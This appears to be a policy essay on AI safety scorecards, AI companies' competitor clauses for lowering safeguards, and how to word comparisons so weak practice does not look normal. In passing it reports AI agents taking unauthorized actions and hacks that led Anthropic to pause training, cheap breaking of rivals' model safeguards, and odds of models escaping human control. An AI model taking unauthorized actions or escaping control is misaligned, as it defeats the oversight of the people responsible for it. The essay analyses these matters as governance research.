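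The institute answers that it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they worked from evidence anyone can read. That is a good defence of factual findings, such as that four of the nine companies have no published safety framework, because these don't depend on who checks them. It is a weaker defence of the letter grades, because a reviewer who thinks that AI could cause human extinction will expect more from a safety plan than one who doesn't, and may give an F where the other would give a C.

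SaferAI's low scores offer only weak support for the panel's severe grading, because the Index borrows its criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI and also uses SaferAI's evidence. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, but releasing them without names would show whether a few harsh reviewers are lowering the overall grades.

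## Do AI companies lower safeguards because of their rivals?

Several AI companies' safety frameworks contain competitor clauses, which describe how rivals' conduct affects the company's own precautions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found explicit or implied clauses of this kind in at least six of the thirteen frameworks it counted in October 2025. The table lists the main ones, along with Anthropic's later change.

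| Date | Company | What it said about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Might adopt its own protocols only if others adopted similar ones |
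| February 2025 | Meta | Would put a model in its most dangerous class only if a catastrophe could not happen without that model |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Might lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Dropped the February sentence, but might relax security if equally capable public models had less |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Would adopt the strongest safeguards only if it had a clear lead or its rivals did the same |

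Anthropic's 2023 exception applied only if the recklessness of "a clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to prevent it. The 2024 version didn't require an emergency. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic would add little to it. It promised that if it used the exception, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

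OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the strictest conditions for lowering safeguards. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. Any such change should therefore leave a public record.

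Meta's wording affects whether a model counts as dangerous in the first place. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that a catastrophe no longer depends on Meta's model. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this test. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools already available, which could include rivals' models.

OpenAI's clause may not last. In May 2026 the company published a separate framework to show how it complies with new laws, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

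### Anthropic's new starting point

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if those measures weren't ready. It dropped the promise in February 2026. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

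The promise had been weaker than it sounded because of the 2024 competitor clause, which was in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals fell short. The new version starts with weaker safeguards and promises to add more if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody can tell what rivals are doing, which Anthropic expects to happen often. In that case, the new policy leaves out strict safeguards that the old one would have kept.

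Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. Whatever other companies do, it still commits to filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and to controls on who can use or copy its models. But it weakened its plans for more dangerous models. For example, it had committed to protecting future models against theft by governments, and it now only recommends this to the industry as a whole.

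### When must Anthropic match its rivals?

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. It describes three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met when AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

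If Anthropic has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for the model's safety, Anthropic must match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, delaying if necessary.

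Under **general upleveling**, if Anthropic has strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it. It need not delay a model to do so. This duty applies to models of any ability.

No scenario covers a close race in which one capable rival is careless. In that case, beyond its standing commitments, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. Its duty to match careful rivals applies only if every rival is careful, so a single careless one removes it.

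This gap may soon matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the automation threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not, though it was uncertain. If its next model does, Anthropic will struggle to show a clear lead, since its chief executive says the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It will also struggle to show that every rival is careful, given how cheaply FAR.AI broke the safeguards on xAI's and Google's models in July, and so neither of the duties to delay would apply.

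Evidence that rivals have good safety practices matters more under Anthropic's new policy. Under the 2024 clause, proof that a rival was careless could release Anthropic from a commitment. Now the strongest commitments don't begin until there is evidence that Anthropic is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Evidence that one rival has a better safeguard can also require Anthropic to improve.

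News of weak safety practice at other companies can still help Anthropic justify going ahead with its own systems. In its regular reports on the risks of its models, Anthropic may argue that they add little to a risk that is already high across the industry. When it makes this argument, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust that helps govern the company must both approve the report.

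### The companies' argument

Suppose several companies have models that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and one releases its model without safeguards. The terrorist can use that one, so the safeguards on the others may protect hardly anyone. If a careful company stops work to build better safeguards, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances. The careful company also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence what governments and other companies do. Anthropic concludes that its restraint could make the world less safe.

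Some precautions may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic (2026) cited a report when it explained its new policy, in which the research institute RAND judged that it is "currently not possible" to protect models from the most capable government hackers and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A pause agreed among companies would be hard to enforce as well. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that each company would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

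A promise that is too hard to keep can also distort a company's judgment. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. If it had relied on its competitor clause, it would have had a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They would rather companies admit what they won't do alone, but they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

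Anthropic changed its policy because it expected careless rivals to overtake a careful company, not because it had seen this happen. It says that a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen".

### What would a company have to prove?

Williams and colleagues accept that it can be sensible to ask how much risk a model adds. But they say that before a company lowers its safeguards because of a rival, it must establish that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk.

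Companies have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model had crossed a threshold. A company would know less about a rival's model, and the rival's public claims may be incomplete or exaggerated.

Safeguards are hard to compare because companies keep some of them secret, and outsiders can't discover all of them by testing a model. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. A company under pressure to release a product is likely to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rival's.

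Whether total risk stays the same depends on the type of danger. For biological weapons, it stays the same only if terrorists know about the rival's poorly protected model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because different models have different strengths. Bad medical advice harms more people as more of them use poorly protected models, whatever rivals are doing. Loss of control is worse still. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, having two roughly doubles the chance of an escape, and having six independent ones raises it to almost 6 percent.

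Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could erode even if companies got all these judgments right. One careless company could prompt the others to cut their safeguards at about the same time. Or each company could accept an increase in risk that looks negligible on its own, and nobody would notice the total rising.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival would slow this erosion but might not stop it. Suppose safeguards at companies A, B and C block 95, 80 and 50 percent of attacks. Under the same promise, B could drop to 60 percent and still be above C, and A could then drop to 70. A's safeguards would then let through 30 percent of attacks instead of 5. Only the clause's separate condition on overall risk could prevent this, and that condition depends on the company's own judgment.

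Regulators in other industries would probably not accept this reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European rules on AI are less clear. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act, appears to let a company consider other models when deciding how well to protect its own from theft. Protecting a model from theft achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable one. Williams and colleagues could not tell whether the code also allows such comparisons for safeguards against a model's harmful behaviour or misuse.

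A company can avoid the problem by measuring its models' danger against a fixed point in the past, even if it makes some of its safeguards depend on rivals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, measures how much a model helps novices to make biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. A careless release by a rival can't change that baseline. Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for judging whether AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

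### Norm, competition or excuse?

A company following a descriptive norm would do roughly what it believes most of its rivals do. The competitor clauses work differently. OpenAI's could apply because of one careless developer, even if every other company was careful. Anthropic's duties depend on who is ahead and whether all its closest rivals are safe. Applying either clause is a strategic calculation, though norms could still influence the people making it.

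Competition explains Anthropic's change better. The company kept the protections it had been able to run at reasonable cost and stopped promising those it thought it might be unable to provide alone, which is what one would expect if cost was the main influence. The executive who spoke of rivals "blazing ahead" was complaining about their speed, not saying that their carelessness had made it normal to be careless.

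But a company can also use competition as an excuse for something it would have done anyway. Anthropic said it also changed its policy because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and because governments had been slow to act. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent." However, Anthropic also promised to match careful rivals, which a company looking only for an excuse had no need to do unless it expected never to have to keep that promise.

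To tell whether competition is a constraint or an excuse, we can look at what companies do when safety becomes more urgent but competition remains fierce. Early in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Events later that year tested this claim.

In August, OpenAI paused some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down because its own safety measures were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a security incident and early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI also introduced monitoring, which Constantin says added about 20 percent to computing costs.

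Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

At the end of November, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release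 of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models.

So companies can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. This weakens the claim that competition leaves them no choice, but doesn't refute it, because a company loses much less from a six-week delay than from an open-ended pause. It also shows that a company may do more than its written policy requires. We can't tell whether OpenAI's pause influenced Anthropic's, because both companies had just had security incidents, which could explain why the pauses came so close together even if Anthropic wasn't imitating OpenAI. In the research on accounting, too, the effects of a shared cause may have been mistaken for contagion.

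### Do good policies spread too?

Anthropic says its first policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. OpenAI's appeared later in 2023, but Google DeepMind's came in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. That was the same month companies committed at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, so pressure from governments may explain part of the spread.

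If the dates are evidence that Anthropic's policy spread to other companies, its escape clause about competitors may have spread too. In the six months after Anthropic broadened that clause in October 2024, five other companies published frameworks that compared their models or safeguards with what was already available elsewhere. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks, so they weren't weakening earlier ones, and all five companies may have thought of the idea independently.

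Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how recruitment can spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would be a case of staff pushing rivals to improve, but Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

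### Could a company use a scorecard as evidence?

No company is known to have cited a scorecard when it weakened a safeguard. Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 change doesn't mention one, and neither does *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced OpenAI's competitor clause. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company would gain little by citing a scorecard in public, and outsiders can't see what staff cite in meetings.

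OpenAI's framework shows how a company could lower its safeguards because of its rivals. When OpenAI's safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers rival models that have crossed the same danger thresholds and "any public evidence of the safeguards applied" to them. This is part of the ordinary review, so the group can take rivals' weak safeguards into account without using the competitor clause. OpenAI has to announce a change only if it uses that clause.

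FAR.AI's tests are public evidence of this kind. Someone at OpenAI who wanted a cheaper safeguard could point out how cheaply attackers can already get dangerous help from Grok 4.5. The competitor clause would still require them to show that Grok had crossed OpenAI's danger threshold and that weakening OpenAI's safeguards wouldn't add to the overall risk. A D for governance in the AI Safety Index would be much less useful to them, because it doesn't show how well any particular model is protected. The risk that a rival lowers its safeguards is greater if a publisher marks undisclosed safeguards as missing, because the rival could wrongly conclude that they don't exist.

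The same tests could also oblige a company to improve. If FAR.AI had broken Anthropic's safeguards in July but not OpenAI's, Anthropic would have had strong evidence that a competitor was doing better. Its own policy would then have required a significant effort to catch up, if it could do so at a similar cost. Anthropic would still need to find out the cost of the defence, because FAR.AI measures the cost of an attack.

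## How should an AI safety comparison be designed?

A safety comparison should first state what safety requires, then name the companies that already meet each requirement and give the others a reason to do the same. Nobody has tested this advice on AI companies. It is based on research about households, shoppers, factories and listed companies, and some parts have much better support than others.

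### State the standard before the results

Readers who know what a company should do can judge its results without comparing it with its rivals. Indonesia's factories improved under ratings tied to pollution law, even though most were breaking it. This is moderately good evidence for grading against an absolute standard. Only common sense supports presenting the standard before the results, since none of the studies of ratings varied the order.

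The AI Safety Index uses absolute standards, but the first key finding on the Future of Life Institute's page for July 2026 is a relative one, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top." A better opening would have been the Institute's request in the December 2025 edition that companies either present a credible plan for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities or make clear that they don't intend to build it.

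Some absolute standards are too far out of reach to use for grading. In the same edition, Stuart Russell asked for proof that companies can hold the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. Nobody can measure that risk yet, and every company would fail, so nobody could use the grade to decide what to do next. It is easier to check whether outsiders tested a model before its release. But companies may stop improving once they reach an attainable standard, as many blue-rated factories seem to have done.

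### Keep averages and titles out of the headline

Schorn (2024), in *Why should I when no one else does?*, reviewed 54 studies that tried to promote environmentally friendly behaviour practised by only a minority. Most of the evidence suggests that telling people how few others do something doesn't persuade them to do it, and in some studies it backfired. Berger, for example, asked customers to use mugs instead of paper cups and told them what share of customers already did, updating the figure every week. Where the figure started at 41 percent, mug use rose to 71 percent. Where it started at 22 percent, mug use fell to 5.5 percent and later to 1.9 percent. Each fall may have caused the next, because customers saw it in the following week's figure. But Berger's study was quasi-experimental, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

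In the very large energy trials, however, publishing an average did no visible harm to the better performers, so the evidence against averages is mixed. But leaving them out of the headline loses little, and an average can be a poor description anyway. The 13 companies in Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, averaged about 40 out of 100. That figure alone would not show a manager that IBM scored 95, or that three companies averaged 78, seven averaged 36 and three averaged 15.

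The case against titles such as "best in class" is weaker. The companies that KLD called generous went on to give less, but probably because their investors disliked the label. In the Californian water experiment, a ranking framed as a contest stopped light users from conserving less, perhaps because it gave them a rank to defend. A publisher can keep that incentive without titles by printing the ranking in a table, where readers will also see how far the top company is from the standard. A table will get less publicity, though, because journalists like a winner.

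### Name a company that already does it

A company can't easily call a precaution impossible if a competitor takes it. In the 2023 Transparency Index, the average score was 37 out of 100 and the highest was 54, but 82 of the 100 indicators were each met by at least one company. A company could therefore have scored 82 by copying what others already disclosed. Reporting that figure is much more useful to someone arguing for disclosure inside a company than reporting only the average.

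The best evidence for this rule comes from American industrial plants, which became more like their cleaner peers and less like their dirtier ones after the government published their greenhouse gas emissions. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the plants also saved money by burning less fuel. In a court case about tugboats, one line's use of radios helped to show that the other lines had been careless not to have them.

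However, a list of existing practices leaves out precautions that no company takes. In AI, these include some of the most important ones, such as having a convincing plan for controlling systems more capable than people. A publisher should list these separately as requirements that no company has met and explain why they are necessary.

### Give every company a next step

The leading company needs credit for what it does and a reason to do more. Schorn describes an experiment by Lalot and colleagues that made some participants feel good about their environmental record. These participants kept up their efforts if they believed that a minority of people shared their values, but eased off if they believed that a majority did. A publisher might therefore do better to tell a leading company that it is unusually careful than to tell it that most others are careful too. This is one experiment on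 individuals, and the Italian energy study found that approval worked best alongside news that most people save energy, so the evidence is weak and partly contradictory.

The July 2026 Index gives credit and next steps, but their quality varies. The Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and anyone can check a year later whether OpenAI has done so. Its request that Anthropic treat prevention as seriously as detection is too vague to check. The Institute gave Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai the same three recommendations in almost the same words.

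Households that came last in the water contest seem to have given up, so companies at the bottom probably most need an achievable step. The Index listed no progress for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. If that is accurate, the publisher shouldn't invent any progress, but it can name one improvement that would raise each company's grade by the next edition. Companies may then do only the easy things, as they mostly did after the July 2025 edition.

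### Report what people in the industry think

A letter grade doesn't show what a company's peers approve of. *They approve but they don't act* (Schorn and Wirth, 2024) makes the same point about the smiley faces on energy reports, which mark a household's behaviour as desirable without showing whether other households approve of it.

Who publishes the comparison matters too. In an experiment by Boenke and colleagues, which Schorn also reviews, news that more people were eating less meat worked better than a plain figure when it came from a researcher, but not when it came from a company representative or a vegan activist. Some executives will regard the Future of Life Institute's grades as an activist's opinion.

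The institute could avoid this problem by surveying engineers and safety staff across the industry about what every developer should do. If, say, 85 percent thought outsiders should test models before release, the report could print that figure beside the list of companies that don't allow it.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling people that most others approve of a practice can make up for telling them that few follow it. Schorn and Wirth showed people videos about paying to offset carbon emissions. Some versions said that most people approve of doing so, some said that few people do it, and some said both. The approval message made the video more persuasive in the first of two experiments but not in the second, and the two messages did not undermine each other in either. Schorn also reviews an older study by Smith and colleagues, in which people's intentions to save energy were weaker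 when the messages conflicted than when they said that most people both approved and acted. In a study of organ donation by Habib and colleagues, the two conflicting messages together produced more registrations than either did alone.

A staff survey also has practical problems. People who worry about safety are more likely to answer, which would exaggerate approval. Others may be afraid to answer; the Index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The publisher would also have to commit to publishing the results before knowing what they were, even though a low figure, such as 30 percent approval, would weaken the norm the survey was meant to reveal.

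### Report real improvement, but expect little from it

If few companies follow a safety practice but the number is growing, a publisher can report the growth. Sparkman and Walton (2017), in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, called this kind of trend a dynamic norm. They told some people that 30 percent of Americans make an effort to eat less meat, and others that 30 percent had started to do so in the last five years. The second group was more interested in eating less meat. At a café, a message about the trend doubled orders of meatless meals.

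Later results have been much weaker. Aldoh and colleagues repeated the comparison with a control group and found no significant effect. A meta-analysis of 79 studies by Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff (2026), *Unpacking Dynamic Norms*, found a correlation of 0.03 to 0.10 between hearing about a trend and acting on it. Even at 0.10, the message explains only 1 percent of the variation in people's behaviour. Messages about a trend worked better when they also said what people approve of. So there is plenty of evidence on this rule, and it supports a very small benefit.

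Reporting improvement is still right because the improvement is real and the companies that made it deserve to have it known. But the publisher needs a trend it can defend, and scores in the AI Safety Index aren't comparable enough between editions to provide one. A count of companies that have published a whistleblowing policy is safer.

Trends can also be bad, like the leading companies' retreat from their pause pledges, and Berger's falling mug figures give some indication of what such news might do. A publisher still has to report these trends, but it can name the companies, describe the commitment each one dropped and ask them to reinstate it.

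### Don't report silence as carelessness

When a company hasn't described a safeguard, the publisher should mark it "not disclosed" and use "not done" only when there is evidence that the safeguard is missing. Suppose three of nine companies say they run a certain test, one says it doesn't and five say nothing. "Only three of nine companies run this test" may then be false, because the true number could be anywhere from three to eight. The Future of Life Institute itself attributed some of the largest gaps between companies in December 2025 partly to limited disclosure.

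No experiment supports this rule, but accuracy is reason enough to follow it. Companies might then prefer to stay silent about their practices. To prevent this, a grader can give a company no credit for a practice it doesn't disclose, while leaving that company out of any claim about how common the practice is.

Showing companies their results before publication would prevent many of these errors. The Transparency Index team let companies dispute its first scores before publishing them. Indonesia gave factories six months to improve before naming them publicly. Most of the worst-rated factories improved, though chance may explain some of that. But six months is a long time in AI, and companies could also use it to prepare a legal and publicity response. A month or two would be enough to correct mistakes and publish a missing policy.

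### Attach consequences to practices

Grades seem to work best when somebody can act on them. Companies with poor environmental ratings cut their emissions if they faced strong competition or heavy regulation, and press releases about dangerous workplaces worked where unions were strong. These findings are correlations, but they come from different industries and agree, so this rule is one of the better-supported ones.

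A government department could refuse to buy models that outsiders haven't tested, and an insurer could charge more to cover a company without a safety framework. Insurers will care about safety frameworks only if their customers may have to pay for accidents. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) covers a proposal that would make those customers more likely to have to pay. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it couldn't defend itself by showing that its rivals took no more care. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

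The more money depends on a grade, the harder companies will work to raise the grade itself. Buyers and insurers should therefore rely on specific practices they can check. A contract should not depend on a margin as small as the one by which Anthropic missed a B- in July.

### The same results, written two ways

Here is a summary of the July 2026 Index that makes weak practice look normal:

> AI companies are failing on safety. Seven experts graded nine leading developers, and the average was a D. Even top-ranked Anthropic got only a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Four companies have no published safety framework. The four top-ranked companies have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their systems came close to certain danger thresholds.

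And here is one that doesn't:

> AI companies should let outsiders test their models before release, and shouldn't build systems unless they can show how to control them. None of the nine companies graded has a convincing plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and the highest grade for this was a D+. Some companies already take other precautions. OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of outside testers. OpenAI had already published its whistleblowing policy, Anthropic published its own in the past year, and xAI should do the same. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai should publish safety frameworks, as the other five companies have. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near certain danger thresholds, and should restore them. Overall grades ranged from a C+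 for Anthropic to Fs for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

Both are accurate.

| First version | Second version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the industry's failure | Opens with two requirements | Readers judge the results against what safety demands |
| Gives the average grade | Leaves it out and gives the range at the end | The average tells a manager what is typical |
| "Even Anthropic, the best in the industry" | Credits Anthropic and OpenAI for particular practices | "Even" implies that nobody can do better, and "best" rewards a C+ |
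| Four companies have no published framework | Names the four and adds that the other five have one | Publishing a framework is what most of them do |
| The top-ranked companies have all weakened their pledges | Names them and says they should restore the pledges | The news is just as bad, but it comes with a demand |

The second version still isn't ideal. It can't include what people in the industry think, because nobody has run the survey. It is also nearly twice as long, and an editor who needs two sentences will probably write something closer to the first.

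### Is this a way of hiding bad news?

Careful framing would mislead the public if it left people thinking that AI companies were safer than the evidence suggests. The second summary carries some risk of this, because someone who skims it may remember the praise for OpenAI and forget the D+. David Krueger, one of the Index's reviewers, called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and a reader who agrees may find the second summary far too calm.

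But these rules don't require a calm tone. In the Californian trial that isolated the effect of judgment, open disapproval helped, so the second version could call the missing plans scandalous too. It shouldn't leave out a failure because it is common. A publisher can check for this by giving each version to a few hundred members of the public and asking them how many companies failed and whether any has a convincing plan for controlling advanced AI. If readers of the second version answer less accurately, it needs rewriting.

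The first version may also mislead. A reader could easily conclude from "AI companies are failing on safety" that the companies differ little, although Anthropic scored eight times as many points as Mistral.

### What should legislators hear?

Legislators deciding whether to regulate need to know how the whole industry is doing more than they need a list of good examples. Axios reasonably concluded from the July Index that the voluntary safety system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place. A list of good examples could even do harm, because news of companies' voluntary efforts has reduced support for regulation in experiments.

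A publisher could therefore write a separate briefing for legislators that lists the precautions no law requires and the number of companies known to neglect each one. This would also be more useful for drafting a bill than a letter grade.

A publisher that writes separate versions of a comparison for different audiences risks looking two-faced. If it congratulates a company in a letter and tells Congress that the same company can't be trusted, someone will compare the documents, and the company will stop believing the praise. Separate versions are defensible if they use the same data, reach the same verdict on each company and are all public. The publisher can then vary what comes first and what it asks each reader to do. It should assume that executives will read the press coverage whatever their own letter says, so the public summary needs the most care.

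### Does wording matter if companies follow the money?

The wording of a comparison may matter very little. Competition explains Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge better than norms do, and the tiny effects of trend messages are a reason to doubt that wording alone can change an industry. A publisher with limited time should probably try to persuade a large customer to use the results before working on the wording.

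Still, better wording takes little effort and can influence where money goes. A customer who reads that two companies take a precaution and a third doesn't can ask the third why, whereas reading that every company is failing gives them no reason to switch. Even if nobody at OpenAI cares about norms, a careless claim that a rival lacks a safeguard could affect a decision there, because OpenAI may take rivals' safeguards into account.

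### Testing it

Researchers could test the two summaries on AI company staff at modest cost. They would first ask participants what share of leading developers take certain precautions, then randomly assign them to read one of the summaries or, as a control, a description of the Index without results. Afterwards, they would ask participants what share of their colleagues approve of each precaution and have them divide a fixed budget between safety testing and a faster release. They could also offer participants a real choice, such as whether to sign up for a briefing on how to introduce one of the precautions.

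The study would need about 390 people per version, or nearly 1,200 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Recruiting that many people is difficult but possible, whereas detecting much smaller effects is not feasible. The post *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions* cites a 2024 analysis that put the effect of trend messages on people's preference for vegetarian meals at 0.07 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take about 3,200 people per version.

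Such a study would measure employees' opinions and choices in a survey, which may have little to do with what their employers do. Researchers can also randomise organisations. Earnhart and Ferraro ran a trial with 328 municipal wastewater plants in Kansas. They sent letters comparing facilities with their peers and estimated the effect on pollution using procedures fixed in advance. A replication is due to finish at the end of December 2026, according to its registry entry, *The Effect of Peer Comparisons on the Behavior of Facilities* (2025). The entry became public about 20 months after the replication began. A scorecard publisher should register its plan before sending anything, so that nobody can suspect it of choosing the outcomes later.

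The obvious version of this trial would be weak with only nine AI companies. Suppose the publisher randomly picked four to receive detailed private reports six months before the other five. Even the clearest possible result, in which all four improved more than any of the other five, would happen by chance once in 126 trials. A less clear result would be hard to distinguish from luck. The reports would also have to stay private for those six months so that the other five companies couldn't react to them.

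Randomising the practices would work better. The publisher could list 40 modest safety practices, such as publishing a summary of outside test results, and randomly choose 20 to feature in the next edition. With nine companies, that gives 360 combinations of company and practice, and featured practices can be compared with unfeatured ones within each company. For half of the featured practices, chosen at random, the publisher would state how few companies follow them. For the other half, it would state that companies should follow them and name one that does. A year later, assessors who didn't know which practices had been featured, or how, would check which ones each company had adopted.

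The analysis would have to allow for the 360 results not being independent, because a company that ignores one request may ignore them all. The publisher would also be holding back 20 recommendations for a year, so it should keep vital precautions out of the experiment and put them in every edition. Before starting, it should publish the list, the definition of adoption and the date of the check, and commit to reporting separately on precautions companies had already taken when the trial began. A fall in those would be the clearest sign that publicity had lowered the norm.
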